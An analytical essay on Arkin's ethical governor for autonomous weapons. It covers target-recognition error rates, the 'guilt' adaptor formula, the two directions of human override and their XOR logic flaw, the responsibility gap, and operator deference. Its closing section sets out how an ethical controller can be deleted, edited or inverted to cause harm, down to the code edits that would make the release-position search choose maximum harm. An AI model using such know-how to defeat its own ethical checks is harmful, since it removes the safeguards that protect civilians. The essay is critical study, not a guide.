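The same arithmetic undermines the certainty value λ. Suppose that engineers trained the perception system on images in which half the people were fighters, and that its certainties were accurate for those images. A certainty of 95 per cent then means that the evidence in the image favours "fighter" over "civilian" by 19 to 1. In the town, civilians outnumber fighters by 19 to 1, which cancels out that evidence, so the true chance that this person is a fighter is 50 per cent. The person would pass a threshold of 95 per cent despite being a clear case of doubt under Article 50.

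A better detector would help. For 95 per cent of the flagged people in the town to be fighters, it would have to flag no more than about one civilian in 380 while still catching 95 per cent of the fighters. A second look would help as much if its errors were independent of the first look's, but they seldom are, because the man whose broom looked like a weapon is still carrying it a minute later. Outside information helps most. If an informant reports that a particular house holds ten armed men and no one else, the base rate in that house is close to 100 per cent.

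The balance of errors is different for surrender. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 enemy soldiers a robot encounters are surrendering, and that its detector catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly reports surrender for 5 per cent of the rest. It would miss a surrender about once in 2,000 encounters, and spare about 50 soldiers in every 1,000 whom it could lawfully have attacked. An army willing to lose those chances to attack would have reason to set the threshold for recognizing surrender very low. The figures would get worse once enemy soldiers learned what the detector looked for.

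Wood argues that a weapon's predictable errors do not necessarily make an attack unlawful. He imagines an enemy headquarters where five to ten civilians also work. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers, plus three to five civilians whose mops and telephones it misidentified as guns. Because the attacker aims both weapons at the headquarters and the drone kills fewer civilians, Wood concludes that the law would require the drone. He acknowledges that some scholars would call even the bomb a breach of distinction.

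His example depends on the headquarters, which is a lawful target whatever the drone sees inside it. The town has no such target, so the detector's flag is the only reason to attack any particular person there. Because half of the flags are wrong, an attacker could not claim to have aimed at a military objective and harmed civilians incidentally. Recognition errors are therefore easier to defend when the attacker has already verified a place as a military target than when a robot searches a population for individuals.

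### How well recognition works in the field

Armed forces publish little about how accurately their systems recognise targets, and the figures that become public measure different things. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers in a US Army corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition system, did so about 60 per cent of the time, and below 30 per cent in snow. A tank is one of the easier things to recognise, and Maven has been developed for more than two years since, but the drop shows how much accuracy a system can lose when conditions change.

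People are harder to detect from the air than vehicles. Researchers often test detectors on VisDrone, a public collection of drone images, mostly of streets in Chinese cities, which labels people who are standing or walking separately from people in other postures. A small, fast detector of the kind that fits on a drone typically scores around 80 out of 100 on cars, a little over 40 on people who are upright and around 30 on the others. Larger models do better. The score combines missed objects and false alarms, so it isn't a percentage of correct answers. The people whom Article 41 protects are often kneeling, crouching or lying down, which puts them in the lower-scoring of the two groups of people. The images were also taken in peacetime, without smoke or camouflage.

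Enemies will also try to defeat the detector. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, the analyst Paul Scharre describes a test for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which engineers spent days training a system to detect approaching Marines. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted across the field, two crept up under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a small fir tree. The system had learned what walking people look like. A surrendering soldier may look just as unlike the training images, even though he isn't trying to hide.

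Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in 2025 that software which steers a drone through its final approach had raised the rate of successful strikes in Ukraine from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. In most such attacks a pilot has already chosen the target, and the software keeps the drone on course when jamming cuts the link. The software improves the drone's ability to hit a target, but not its ability to identify whether the target is lawful.

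The most consequential figure on civilian status comes from Gaza, where +972 Magazine's sources said the Israeli army checked several hundred people whom the Lavender system had marked as militants and found that it had correctly identified about 90 per cent of them. They also said that the system had marked some 37,000 people at its peak, so a 10 per cent error rate would mean about 3,700 were wrongly marked. The military denies using a system to identify militants in this way. Unlike the detector's 95 per cent in the town, the 90 per cent figure already accounts for the base rate, because the officers checked people whom the system had flagged. It would not hold if the army lowered the score at which it counted someone as a militant, and the sources said the army did change that threshold.

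There is no comparable figure for surrender. Wood relies on press accounts of the South Korean guns, and these accounts give no error rate. The guns also have an easy task, since they stand still and watch a border zone where almost nobody has a reason to walk. Supporting the prototype's assumption would require a test with footage of soldiers surrendering in many ways, at different distances, in rain, smoke and darkness, with some of them wounded and some only pretending. The results would need to show how many surrenders the system missed in each condition, because an average would hide the conditions in which it fails.

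## Artificial guilt as a brake on force

However well robots learn to recognise people, some strikes will kill civilians whom nobody expected to harm. The governor keeps no record of how earlier strikes turned out, so a bad mistake would not make it stricter afterwards. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes a prototype component that responds to such mistakes. The adaptor compares the harm the robot expected with the harm it observes, converts the excess into a number called guilt, and withdraws weapons as the number rises.

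Arkin and colleagues use "guilt" to mean only a variable that can change what the robot does, not a feeling. *Moving Up the Food Chain* describes one of Arkin's earlier robots, a six-legged machine modelled on a praying mantis, with variables for hunger, fear and sex drive. Its fear variable jumped to a high value when a green object, standing for a predator, came into view, and dropped to zero when the object disappeared.

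### How the adaptor calculates guilt

After the robot fires, it estimates the damage from its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. The adaptor then compares this with the governor's forecast for three types of harm: civilian casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian buildings. Guilt rises if, for any type,

*d* − *d̂* > *t*

where *d* is the observed harm, *d̂* is the forecast and *t* is a margin that the designers choose. With a margin of zero for civilian casualties, any unexpected death counts. Criticism from operators or other friendly personnel can also raise the value.

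To decide how much guilt to add, the group adapted a formula that the psychologists Smits and De Boeck published in 2003. Their model gives the probability, *P*, that a person feels guilty in a particular situation:

logit(*P*) = *a*(*β* − *θ*)

Here *β* is the situation's power to provoke guilt, *θ* is the person's guilt threshold, *a* is a weight for the situation, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The adaptor uses the right-hand side but treats the result as an amount of guilt instead of the log-odds of feeling any:

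Guilt = *a*(*β* − *θ*), where *β* = *σ*₁*β*₁ + *σ*₂*β*₂ + *σ*₃*β*₃ + *σ*₄*β*₄ + *τ*

The term *τ* comes from the operator's input. People set *θ* for each robot before the mission, and a high enough value would in effect switch the adaptor off. The four components of *β* had these weights in the group's demonstration:

| Component | Weight (*σ*) |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Civilian casualties | 1 |
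| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 25 |

The factor *a* is 1 for missions of low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. Arkin and colleagues chose all of these numbers arbitrarily and warn against using them on real missions.

### A simulated mission

In the demonstration, an unmanned helicopter patrols between two approved strike zones with GBU bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. The mission has medium necessity, and the maximum guilt is 100. In one zone the robot bombs an enemy unit, having forecast no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then find that the bomb killed two civilians, and the robot's own sensors show a badly damaged civilian building. The adaptor calculates:

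0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

Both *θ* and *τ* are evidently zero here. The software has to treat zero times infinity as zero. In ordinary computer arithmetic the result is "not a number", which never counts as exceeding a threshold, so a program that didn't handle this case would never withdraw a weapon.

Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, and the most destructive classes have the lowest. The guilt value of 57.75 exceeds the threshold for the bombs, so the adaptor disables them. In the other zone the robot has to use Hellfires, so their threshold must be higher than 57.75. The missile strike also kills more civilians than forecast, which raises guilt to 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon.

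Under the published weights, that missile strike must have added at least 42.25 to the guilt total. A single unexpected death, counted as an error of one category, would have added only 38.25 and brought the total to 96. The robot might then have kept its chain gun, depending on the gun's threshold.

Guilt cannot fall during a mission. Once the adaptor has disabled every weapon, the robot can still do work such as reconnaissance, but it cannot fire again until people complete an after-action review. An operator can lift the restriction earlier by explicitly accepting responsibility and submitting to an external review.

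### Expected deaths add no guilt

Suppose the robot forecasts ten civilian deaths, the governor approves the strike and ten civilians die. The observed harm does not exceed the forecast, so the adaptor does not run the formula and adds no guilt. One of the formula's four components counts every civilian casualty, whether expected or not, but it matters only if something else has triggered the calculation. If the same strike also damaged a house unexpectedly, guilt would rise by 26.25, of which the ten deaths would account for 7.5. A strike that unexpectedly killed one person would add 38.25.

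The adaptor therefore measures mainly how wrong the forecast was. This is partly deliberate, since Arkin and colleagues hold that guilt should result only from unintended effects, and the governor has already permitted the expected deaths. But at necessity level 5 the governor permits any amount of harm, so a robot that always forecast heavy casualties correctly could go on killing civilians without adding any guilt. Designers could count every civilian death, whether or not it was forecast, but they would also have to give each death more weight, because at a weight of 1 it would take 134 deaths on a medium-necessity mission to disable every weapon.

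The calculation also doesn't match the description. Arkin and colleagues define the heavily weighted component as the *number* of civilian casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allows. The bomb strike killed two people, yet the calculation uses 1 because the forecast was off by one category. If necessity allowed no deaths and the software had counted people, guilt would have been 95.25. Because the software counts categories instead, each extra death within the same category would add only 0.75.

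The scaling factor is harder to defend. The same bomb strike would have added 77 to the robot's guilt on a low-necessity mission and only 38.5 on a high-necessity one, so a robot on an important mission could make more such mistakes before losing its weapons. This weakens the brake on the missions where the governor already lets the robot cause the most harm. A mission's importance also doesn't make an error in a harm estimate any smaller.

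### What the adaptor can prevent

The adaptor responds only after harm has occurred. It can make a repetition less likely, but it has no effect on a robot that fires once per mission. Each robot also has its own guilt value, so if thirty drones carried the same faulty detector, each could make the same mistake before its value rose, unless people noticed the pattern and grounded them all.

Even for later strikes, the adaptor depends on someone discovering the harm. In the simulation, nearby soldiers found the two dead civilians. Without the soldiers, the robot would have registered only the damage to the building, and guilt would have been 18.75 instead of 57.75. A drone that could not see the people inside a house before a strike is unlikely to detect their bodies in the rubble afterwards, and an investigation on the ground may take days. The soldiers best placed to report civilian deaths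 may also rely on the robot for protection, which gives them a reason not to search thoroughly.

The response may not suit the mistake either. Switching to a smaller weapon helps if the robot underestimated a blast, but much less if it mistook farmers for fighters, because it can make that mistake again with a chain gun. Disabling all weapons at once or requiring a person to confirm each target would be safer after such an error.

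Arkin and colleagues reply to some of these objections by pointing out that the design can only make the robot less destructive as mistakes accumulate. They argue that a robot able to lay down its arms after unexpected events is better than one that cannot. That is true if commanders use robots in the same way with or without the adaptor, but not if the adaptor persuades them to send robots on missions they would otherwise have considered too risky for civilians.

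### Why Arkin chose guilt

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt sorts the moral emotions into four groups:

- Emotions that condemn others: contempt, anger and disgust.
- Emotions about oneself: shame, embarrassment and guilt.
- Emotions about the suffering of others: compassion.
- Emotions that praise others: gratitude and elevation, the uplift people feel on seeing someone act well.

Arkin wanted the robot to respond to its own conduct, so he looked to emotions about oneself. Shame condemns the whole person, but guilt condemns only a particular act and so leaves room to do better. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *guilty robots make it into nyt*, reproduce a press account in which Arkin considers remorse, compassion and shame, and settles on guilt because it can condemn specific behaviour and generate constructive change. Guilt was also the more practical choice, because Smits and De Boeck's model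 already had a guilt threshold like the one in Arkin's design, whereas psychologists had produced few models of compassion that a programmer could use.

Arkin and colleagues concede that some people may consider the lack of compassion a serious deficit in a battlefield robot, and they hoped to represent compassion more directly later. Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots* lists compassion, empathy, sympathy and remorse as candidates for robots that care for children or the elderly. *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots*, by Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen, describes a plan to use the guilt formula for empathy in the robot for Parkinson's patients, changing only the inputs and the resulting behaviour. The robot would express its "empathy" through speech, gesture and its distance from people. If the same weighted sum with a threshold can serve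 for both emotions, very little in it is specific to guilt.

### Guilt or a circuit breaker

The adaptor adds up separate events and shuts down the robot's weapons in stages as the total rises. The weapons then stay off until someone resets the system. The total works much like penalty points on a driving licence, which accumulate with each offence until the driver loses the licence, and it no more measures remorse than those points do.

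Calling the adaptor a circuit breaker would leave out the idea that the robot should learn from what it did. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, defines "machine guilt" by its function. A robot must be able to represent that it did something wrong and how serious the wrong was, and it needs a mechanism by which these representations change how it evaluates possible actions in future. The adaptor has a rough version of both representations but lacks the mechanism, because disabling a bomb does not change what the base controller proposes or what the governor permits. Arkin and colleagues planned for the after-action review to produce new prohibitions, but they had not built that part.

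The prototype also loses the focus on a specific act that made Arkin prefer guilt to shame. It adds every mistake to a single total, without recording which acts contributed, and then restricts the robot in all later situations. This is closer to judging the robot than judging the act. The adaptor also does not make amends, although Smits and De Boeck treat the urge to do so as part of guilt. A robot that called for medical help for the civilians it had wounded would come closer to guilt and do more for the victims.

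Other researchers add a guilt signal during training, where it can affect an agent's choices before the agent does any harm. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) adds such a signal to the rewards of software agents that learn by trial and error in a simulated lottery with social consequences. It bases the signal's strength on published research on human brains and behaviour, which is more principled than choosing it arbitrarily. But data on how guilty people feel over a lottery are no basis for deciding how many civilian deaths should disable a missile.

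"Circuit breaker" would be a more accurate name for the prototype as built, and the word "guilt" could lead people to blame the machine. The Gradient describes a 2012 experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game and wrongly told players that they had not found enough items to win. Afterwards, 65 per cent of them held the robot accountable to some degree, while nobody held a vending machine accountable. A weapon that reports its own guilt could similarly draw blame away from the people who chose its thresholds.

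### Whether restraint needs a feeling

Arkin argues for emotionless robots because he thinks fear, anger and the desire for revenge lead soldiers to commit atrocities, a claim he supports with US Army surveys of soldiers. A designer can leave those emotions out and add only something that works like guilt. In a survey by Arkin's own group, 75 per cent of respondents did not want anger in a military robot, according to his final report. But 59 per cent thought sympathy, which the prototype leaves out, would be beneficial, while only 49 per cent thought so of guilt.

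Critics reply that emotions also stop people from killing. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that compassion is an important check on the killing of civilians, and that a dictator could use robots against his own people without fear that his troops would turn on him. George Orwell described having a chance to shoot an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War. The soldier was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands, and Orwell did not fire because the man was so visibly a fellow creature.

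Arkin and colleagues answer that the laws of war already contain much of this compassion, so a robot that obeys them strictly shows compassion to civilians, the wounded and others the law protects. This is a good answer for a wounded soldier, but it does not cover the soldier Orwell spared, who had not surrendered and was a lawful target. A governor would have spared him only if its orders did not call for attacks on lone soldiers, because nobody would have written a rule in advance about a soldier holding up his trousers. The answer does not cover the dictator either, because he would write the robot's orders.

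Still, compassion is unreliable. A soldier who spares an enemy one morning may shoot a prisoner that afternoon after a friend's death, and Arkin's robot would do neither. The disagreement is partly about whether soldiers' emotions prevent more deaths than they cause, and partly about whether mercy the law does not require is worth keeping even if rare.

The Gradient holds that a robot could correct its moral errors without any capacity for pain. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, argue instead that a robot's morality should grow out of its own body and experience. They object that a robot following rules imposed from outside would have to understand them fully, reason perfectly and perceive every situation accurately. Their proposed robot has internal variables that work like hormones and learns right and wrong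 by interacting with others. If it saw one person hit another and heard the victim cry out, it should feel an appropriate emotion and step in.

Balkenius and colleagues give anger and compassion as examples of appropriate emotions. A weapon built this way might spare Orwell's soldier, but its anger might also lead it to attack the man who shot its operator, the kind of revenge Arkin set out to avoid. They also expect robots with different histories to develop different values, so an army that tested one drone would learn little about how the next would behave. Simulated hormones are variables in a program, and although they could make the robot's restraint more flexible, they would not settle whether it felt anything.

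## Human overrides and the assignment of responsibility

The responsibility advisor requires an operator to accept responsibility before every mission and every override of the governor. An operator who restores weapons that the adaptor has disabled must also accept responsibility for doing so. Arkin and colleagues presented the advisor partly as an answer to critics who argue that nobody could fairly be blamed when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully.

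### Accepting a mission

The prototype takes the operator through five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military identity number and the date of their latest training. The software checks these against a server that stands in for the military network.
2. The operator chooses a mission from a list that a commander has already approved, and can read its history or rehearse it in simulation.
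3. The screen displays the mission's obligations one at a time, in plain language. The operator clicks to confirm each one, then sees related cases from the news and the laws that applied to them.
4. The screen displays any prohibitions that are new or different since the operator's training.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the software passes the rules to the governor.

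The advisor displays every obligation because each mission has its own. It displays only changes to the prohibitions, because operators are supposed to know the standing ones from their training.

Under the design, operators should understand why each obligation is justified, how the robot will identify its targets and how it will choose a proportionate response, but none of the five steps tests whether they do. Before the simulated convoy mission, an operator could confirm that "enemy convoys must be engaged" without learning that the table of acceptable harm allowed the robot to kill the people in a parked taxi.

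The group's feasibility test did not address this. One experimenter played a naive user who logged on and tried to start two missions. In the cemetery scenario, the advisor correctly displayed both the obligation to attack enemy soldiers and the prohibition on attacking them near cultural property. The other scenario came from a video in which an American Apache helicopter fired on three men planting a roadside bomb, killing two and wounding the third. The pilot was then told to kill the wounded man. In this scenario, the advisor displayed the rules on prisoners.

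The test showed that the software could find and display the right text. It could not show whether the text changes anyone's decisions, because the only user was a member of the research team. Arkin and colleagues said further experiments would examine whether advised users follow the laws of war more closely than unadvised ones, but they reported no such comparison. Advice given before take-off would also be hard to apply in the Apache case, because the instruction to kill reached the pilot during the attack.

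### Stopping a strike and forcing one

During the mission, people can override the governor in either direction. A single operator can stop a strike that the governor has permitted, without explaining or confirming anything first. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that this control was like a big red button that says "don't shoot".

Firing after the governor has refused is much harder. Two people must send separate coded authorisations, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, and neither message may come from the robot. The screen lists each prohibition the strike would break, with an explanation that can include the text of the law. The operator must tick every prohibition. The system then notifies higher authorities and lawyers, both in the US military and in international bodies. Arkin hoped this would discourage illegal attacks.

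Arkin and colleagues justify the override with Walzer's view that leaders may override the laws of war only in the face of an "imminent catastrophe" and must bear the guilt. They conclude that a robot should never make that choice. Once people override the governor, the group regards the robot as an extension of the soldier and holds the operators fully responsible.

Requiring two people to authorise an override is a weaker safeguard if one of them commands the other. A second opinion can also be wrong, as it was when a military lawyer told an Apache crew in Iraq in 2007 that men could not surrender to an aircraft.

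The procedure also treats different kinds of refusal alike. The governor might refuse a strike because it would destroy a hospital, or because staff forgot to list a type of truck in the mission's orders. Both lead to warnings and require an override. Officers who had to click through warnings for many lawful strikes might stop reading them, and then miss the one about the hospital. A better interface would distinguish unlawful strikes from strikes missing from the mission's orders.

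Arkin and colleagues have doubts about the firing override and write that it "may be wise to omit it entirely", so that the system can err only on the side of not firing. Omitting the override would prevent operators from forcing an unlawful strike, but the governor could still permit one by mistake, so the stop button would remain necessary.

### One signal with two meanings

The group combines the governor's setting with the operator's override in a single table:

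| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Final permission |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire |
| May fire | No | Can fire |
| May fire | Yes | Cannot fire |

This is an exclusive OR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. If *G* is the governor's permission and *O* is the override, the final permission is

*P* = *G* XOR *O*

The same override signal therefore releases the weapon if the governor has refused and blocks it if the governor has agreed. The governor recalculates its answer for every proposal, so the answer could change while an override is still in force. The following sequence is an inference from the table, not a failure that anyone has observed:

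| Event | *G* | *O* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The governor permits a strike on a convoy | True | False | Can fire |
| The operator sees children nearby and stops the strike | True | True | Cannot fire |
| The convoy drives up to a protected mosque, and the governor refuses | False | True | Can fire |

In the last row, the operator and the governor both oppose the strike, but the formula still allows it. If the base controller then proposed the attack again, as it would in the group's demonstrations, the drone would fire.

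The written procedures would prevent this fault if the software enforced them. Arkin and colleagues describe the stop as setting the permission to false, and the weapon cannot be released while it stays false. A firing override also needs two authorisations, and pressing the stop button supplies neither. But the formula has only one input for both kinds of override, and the published design does not specify how long an override lasts or whether a change in the governor's setting cancels it. A programmer could therefore introduce the fault by following only the table, though they would probably avoid it by following the text.

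Another part of the design could cause the same fault. Arkin and colleagues allow an operator who stops a strike to remove the obligation to carry it out. The governor would then refuse the strike because no obligation required it. If the override signal were still on, it would reverse that refusal and the robot could fire.

Separate signals would solve the problem. Let *S* be a stop and *A* a firing authorisation from two people:

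*P* = (*G* OR *A*) AND NOT *S*

This gives the same result as the group's table in all four rows, but a stop now blocks the weapon whatever the governor's output. The authorisation should also expire after the strike that the two people reviewed; otherwise it would release the weapon against the next target too. Without a firing override, the formula is *P* = *G* AND NOT *S*.

### The responsibility gap

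Recording who approved a strike is useful only if it is fair to blame that person for the result. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that responsibility requires control, which means that people must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely. The manual for an ordinary machine describes what it will do, so a person who uses the machine as instructed can predict the results and accepts responsibility for them. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

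Machines that keep learning while in use break this arrangement. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias argues that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face cases in which nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

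Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally be a war crime, and considers three candidates:

- The designers built the weapon to make its own choices, and may have warned the army about its limits.
- The commander ordered its use but did not choose the target.
- The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless.

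Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He finds none of the three candidates satisfactory and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Other critics object that killing by machine violates human dignity, an objection that would apply even if someone could be held responsible for every death.

### Arkin's reply

Arkin and colleagues answer that people can accept responsibility openly and in advance. These people include the commander who authorises a mission, anyone who overrides the governor, the person who writes the rules of engagement and the person who translates them into software. Arkin and colleagues also require military personnel to be in charge of the robot, because civilian operators have no legal authority to carry out lethal operations.

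They add that the governor is not the kind of machine that worried Matthias. Its rules are written in symbols, and Matthias says that people can inspect and correct the rules of such a system. Only the ethical adaptor is meant to change the rules, and the group would allow this only between missions, with an explanation to the operator before the next one.

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person could accept responsibility for a machine's unpredictable acts in exchange for the prestige of holding an office. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command provides a way to decide who is responsible.

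The main objection is that accepting responsibility does not give anyone control. Suppose an operator reads and understands every rule and types her name. The drone then mistakes a man carrying a camera tripod for a fighter with a rocket launcher, the governor applies its rules correctly to the wrong identification, and the drone kills him. The governor's rules can be inspected, but the recognition system is probably a neural network, and Matthias points out that nobody can look up what such a network has learned. Investigators know from the operator's signature whom to question, but signing did not help her prevent the death. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

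Even if the rejoinder is correct, some people can still be blamed. The operator and her commander controlled the decision to launch. If they knew that the detector often confused tools with weapons and sent the drone over a busy market anyway, they could fairly be blamed. If nobody had tested the detector, the officials who put it into service would be at fault. The responsibility gap is then limited to deaths that careful people could not have foreseen, and armies already face such cases when a guided missile malfunctions. The state can still owe compensation, since Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes it responsible for violations by its forces. Sparrow's argument keeps some of its force because a robot that selects the wrong person, unlike a missile with a broken fin, has made the kind of choice for which a soldier could stand trial.

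The advisor would help investigators more if it recorded everyone who shaped the strike, including the people who set the certainty thresholds and the table of acceptable harm. The prototype's final screen collects only the operator's name, but respondents in the group's opinion survey also blamed designers. Arkin told the army that they blamed the designer of a remotely controlled robot 31 per cent less than the designer of an autonomous one. Forty per cent of respondents held the autonomous robot itself responsible to a significant or very significant extent.

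### Operators who defer to the machine

The stop button gives the operator control during the mission only if she questions the robot's judgement in time, and there is good evidence that people often don't. This weakens any defence of the advisor that relies on the button.

In 2024 *Scientific Reports* published two experiments by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, including Alan Wagner, who had helped design the responsibility advisor. Participants in a simulated drone mission judged from brief images whether people were enemies or civilians, then heard a robot's opinion and could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. The robot's opinions were random, but participants reversed their judgement in most cases when it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 per cent. The participants were not trained drone operators, and the images were deliberately hard to judge,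 but operators in war also have to judge unclear images quickly.

Training may help less than the advisor's first step assumes. In a study published the same year, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course could therefore leave an operator more deferential to the system than before.

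Deference to automated systems has already affected real strikes. In 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and the British inquiry noted that Patriot crews were trained to trust the system. In Gaza, the sources who described officers spending only seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions said the officers mainly checked whether the target was a man. The Israeli military says its analysts examine each target independently.

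An operator's deference to the governor is most dangerous when the governor permits a strike, because accepting a mistaken permission lets the robot kill someone, whereas accepting a refusal leaves the weapon blocked. This matters for any policy that relies on human judgement over the use of force, because the operator is least likely to question the governor when only she could stop the strike.

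Holbrook's participants judged first and still changed their minds, so asking the operator to identify the target before seeing the governor's answer may not be enough. Airports keep baggage screeners alert by inserting false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures and recording who misses them. An army could similarly disconnect the weapon, show operators simulated approvals that they ought to stop, and take those who let them through off duty. None of this would help if jamming cut the radio link, because the drone could then act on the governor's permission and the operator could not stop it.

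## How a small change turns an ethical controller into a harmful one

A stray override signal could accidentally reverse the governor's output, and someone with access to the software could reverse it deliberately. Inversion means changing an ethical controller so that it uses the same abilities to cause harm. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) inverted the controller of a small laboratory robot by changing one line of code.

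### The two-button game

The experiment imitates a shell game, the street swindle in which a player bets on which cup hides a ball. Vanderelst and Winfield imagine a robot assistant with X-ray vision that stops the player from choosing the wrong cup. In their laboratory, two 60-centimetre humanoid robots called Naos played the assistant and the human player. Two marked spots on the floor served as buttons, which a robot pressed by walking onto them. The researchers told only the assistant which button was correct.

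The assistant ran an "ethical layer", which sits on top of a robot's ordinary controller much as the governor does. About once a second, it went through four steps:

1. It generated five possible actions: stay put, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point to the left button or point to the right button.
2. It predicted where both robots would end up after each action. It inferred the player's goal from the direction of walking and assumed that the player would follow any pointing. It also assumed that the robots would stop if they came within half a metre of each other.
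3. It scored each predicted outcome.
4. It carried out the action with the highest score, as long as the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 0.2.

The score for either robot is

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*d* − *t*)))

where *d* is the robot's final distance in metres from the wrong button, *β* is 10 and *t* is 0.25. A robot standing on the wrong button has *d* = 0 and scores 1 / (1 + e^2.5), or about 0.08. A robot one metre away from it scores 1 / (1 + e^−7.5), or about 0.999.

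The software calculated one score for the player, *q*ₕ, and another for the assistant, *q*ₑ. A single line then combined them into the value the assistant tried to maximise, and the researchers changed only that line:

| Assistant | Value it maximised | When the player headed for the correct button | When the player headed for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | *q*ₕ | It did nothing | It pointed to the correct button, and the player switched |
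| Competitive, or egoistic | *q*ₑ | It walked to the correct button and blocked the player | It walked to the correct button, and the player went to the wrong one |
| Aggressive | −*q*ₕ | It pointed to the wrong button, and the player switched | It did nothing |

If the player is walking towards the wrong button and the assistant does nothing, the player scores 0.08. If the assistant points to the correct button, the player turns round and scores close to 1, so the ethical assistant points. The minus sign changes these scores to −0.08 and nearly −1, so the aggressive assistant does nothing and lets the player lose. It gains nothing from this, since it never goes to the correct button itself.

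The demonstration was small: the published plots show 18 trials, three for each of the six combinations of assistant and starting direction. The player was a robot programmed to follow pointing, so the experiment could not show whether a person would be misled. The drone simulations by Holbrook and colleagues suggest that many people would be misled.

### How far the argument reaches

Vanderelst and Winfield call their result "hardly surprising". To help someone, a robot has to know what she wants and predict what she will do and how she will respond to advice, and it needs the same knowledge to harm her efficiently. They argue that as ethical robots come to understand people's weaknesses and desires better, unscrupulous people will be able to use the robots to do more harm.

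The argument is sound, but reversing a score leads a robot toward only the harms that the score measures. The game has one good button and one bad one, so avoiding the best outcome produces the worst. Suppose a care robot's score recorded only whether a patient had taken the right pill. Reversing it would make the patient miss the pill, but it would not lead the robot to choose the most dangerous drug in the cupboard.

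A robot also needs much of the knowledge for reasons unrelated to ethics. To avoid pedestrians, a driverless car must predict where they will walk, whether or not it has an ethical component. Vanderelst and Winfield reply that explicit ethics concentrates a robot's behaviour in a few rules, so an attacker has less to change. That is a real danger, though a few rules are also easier to inspect and guard.

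### Three changes to the governor

Deleting the governor, editing its rules and reversing its answer have different effects, as the group's two published scenarios show. The results below follow from the design, and nobody has reported testing them.

| Change | Soldiers at the funeral in the cemetery | Convoy near the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | Strike blocked | Strike allowed from a position that spares the hospital |
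| Delete the governor | Strike goes ahead | Strike goes ahead with no search for a safer position |
| Remove the landmark rule | Strike allowed if the expected harm is acceptable | No difference |
| Reverse the final answer | Strike goes ahead | Strike blocked |

Deleting the governor leaves an ordinary autonomous weapon that attacks every enemy it identifies. This is probably the easiest change, because the governor is an add-on component. Editing a rule is harder to notice, since the robot behaves normally until that rule matters. Switching a constraint's active flag to "inactive" would be enough to disable it, although the design's two-key permission is meant to protect constraints based on the laws of war from such changes.

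Reversing the governor's final answer gives the strangest result, because the drone would refuse lawful strikes it was ordered to make and carry out the ones the governor had rejected. Its commanders would probably notice quickly. The drone still wouldn't hunt civilians, because its base controller proposes attacks only on targets identified as enemies. Someone who wanted it to hunt civilians would have to change the base controller or the recognition system, and deleting the governor would then be more useful than reversing it.

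The search for a release position is more like the Nao's ethical layer, because it chooses among options using a score that can be reversed. The prototype keeps the position with the least expected harm, but an inverted version would keep the one with the most. Inverting the published algorithm would take two edits, one to the comparison and one to the starting "minimum" of infinity. If only the comparison were reversed, no position's expected harm could exceed the starting value, so the search would never select one.

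The other checks would still limit the inverted search. The hospital prohibition would rule out positions that damaged the hospital, and the table of acceptable harm would reject a bomb on the apartment building at the scenario's necessity level of 2. But at level 5, where the table sets no limit, the governor could approve a bomb that destroyed both the convoy and the apartment building. The ethical adaptor would not react to the deaths because the robot had forecast them.

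### Lists of protected places

An army that wanted to destroy hospitals could find them with the same detector or map that the governor uses to protect them. It could do this by copying the governor's data, without altering the governor.

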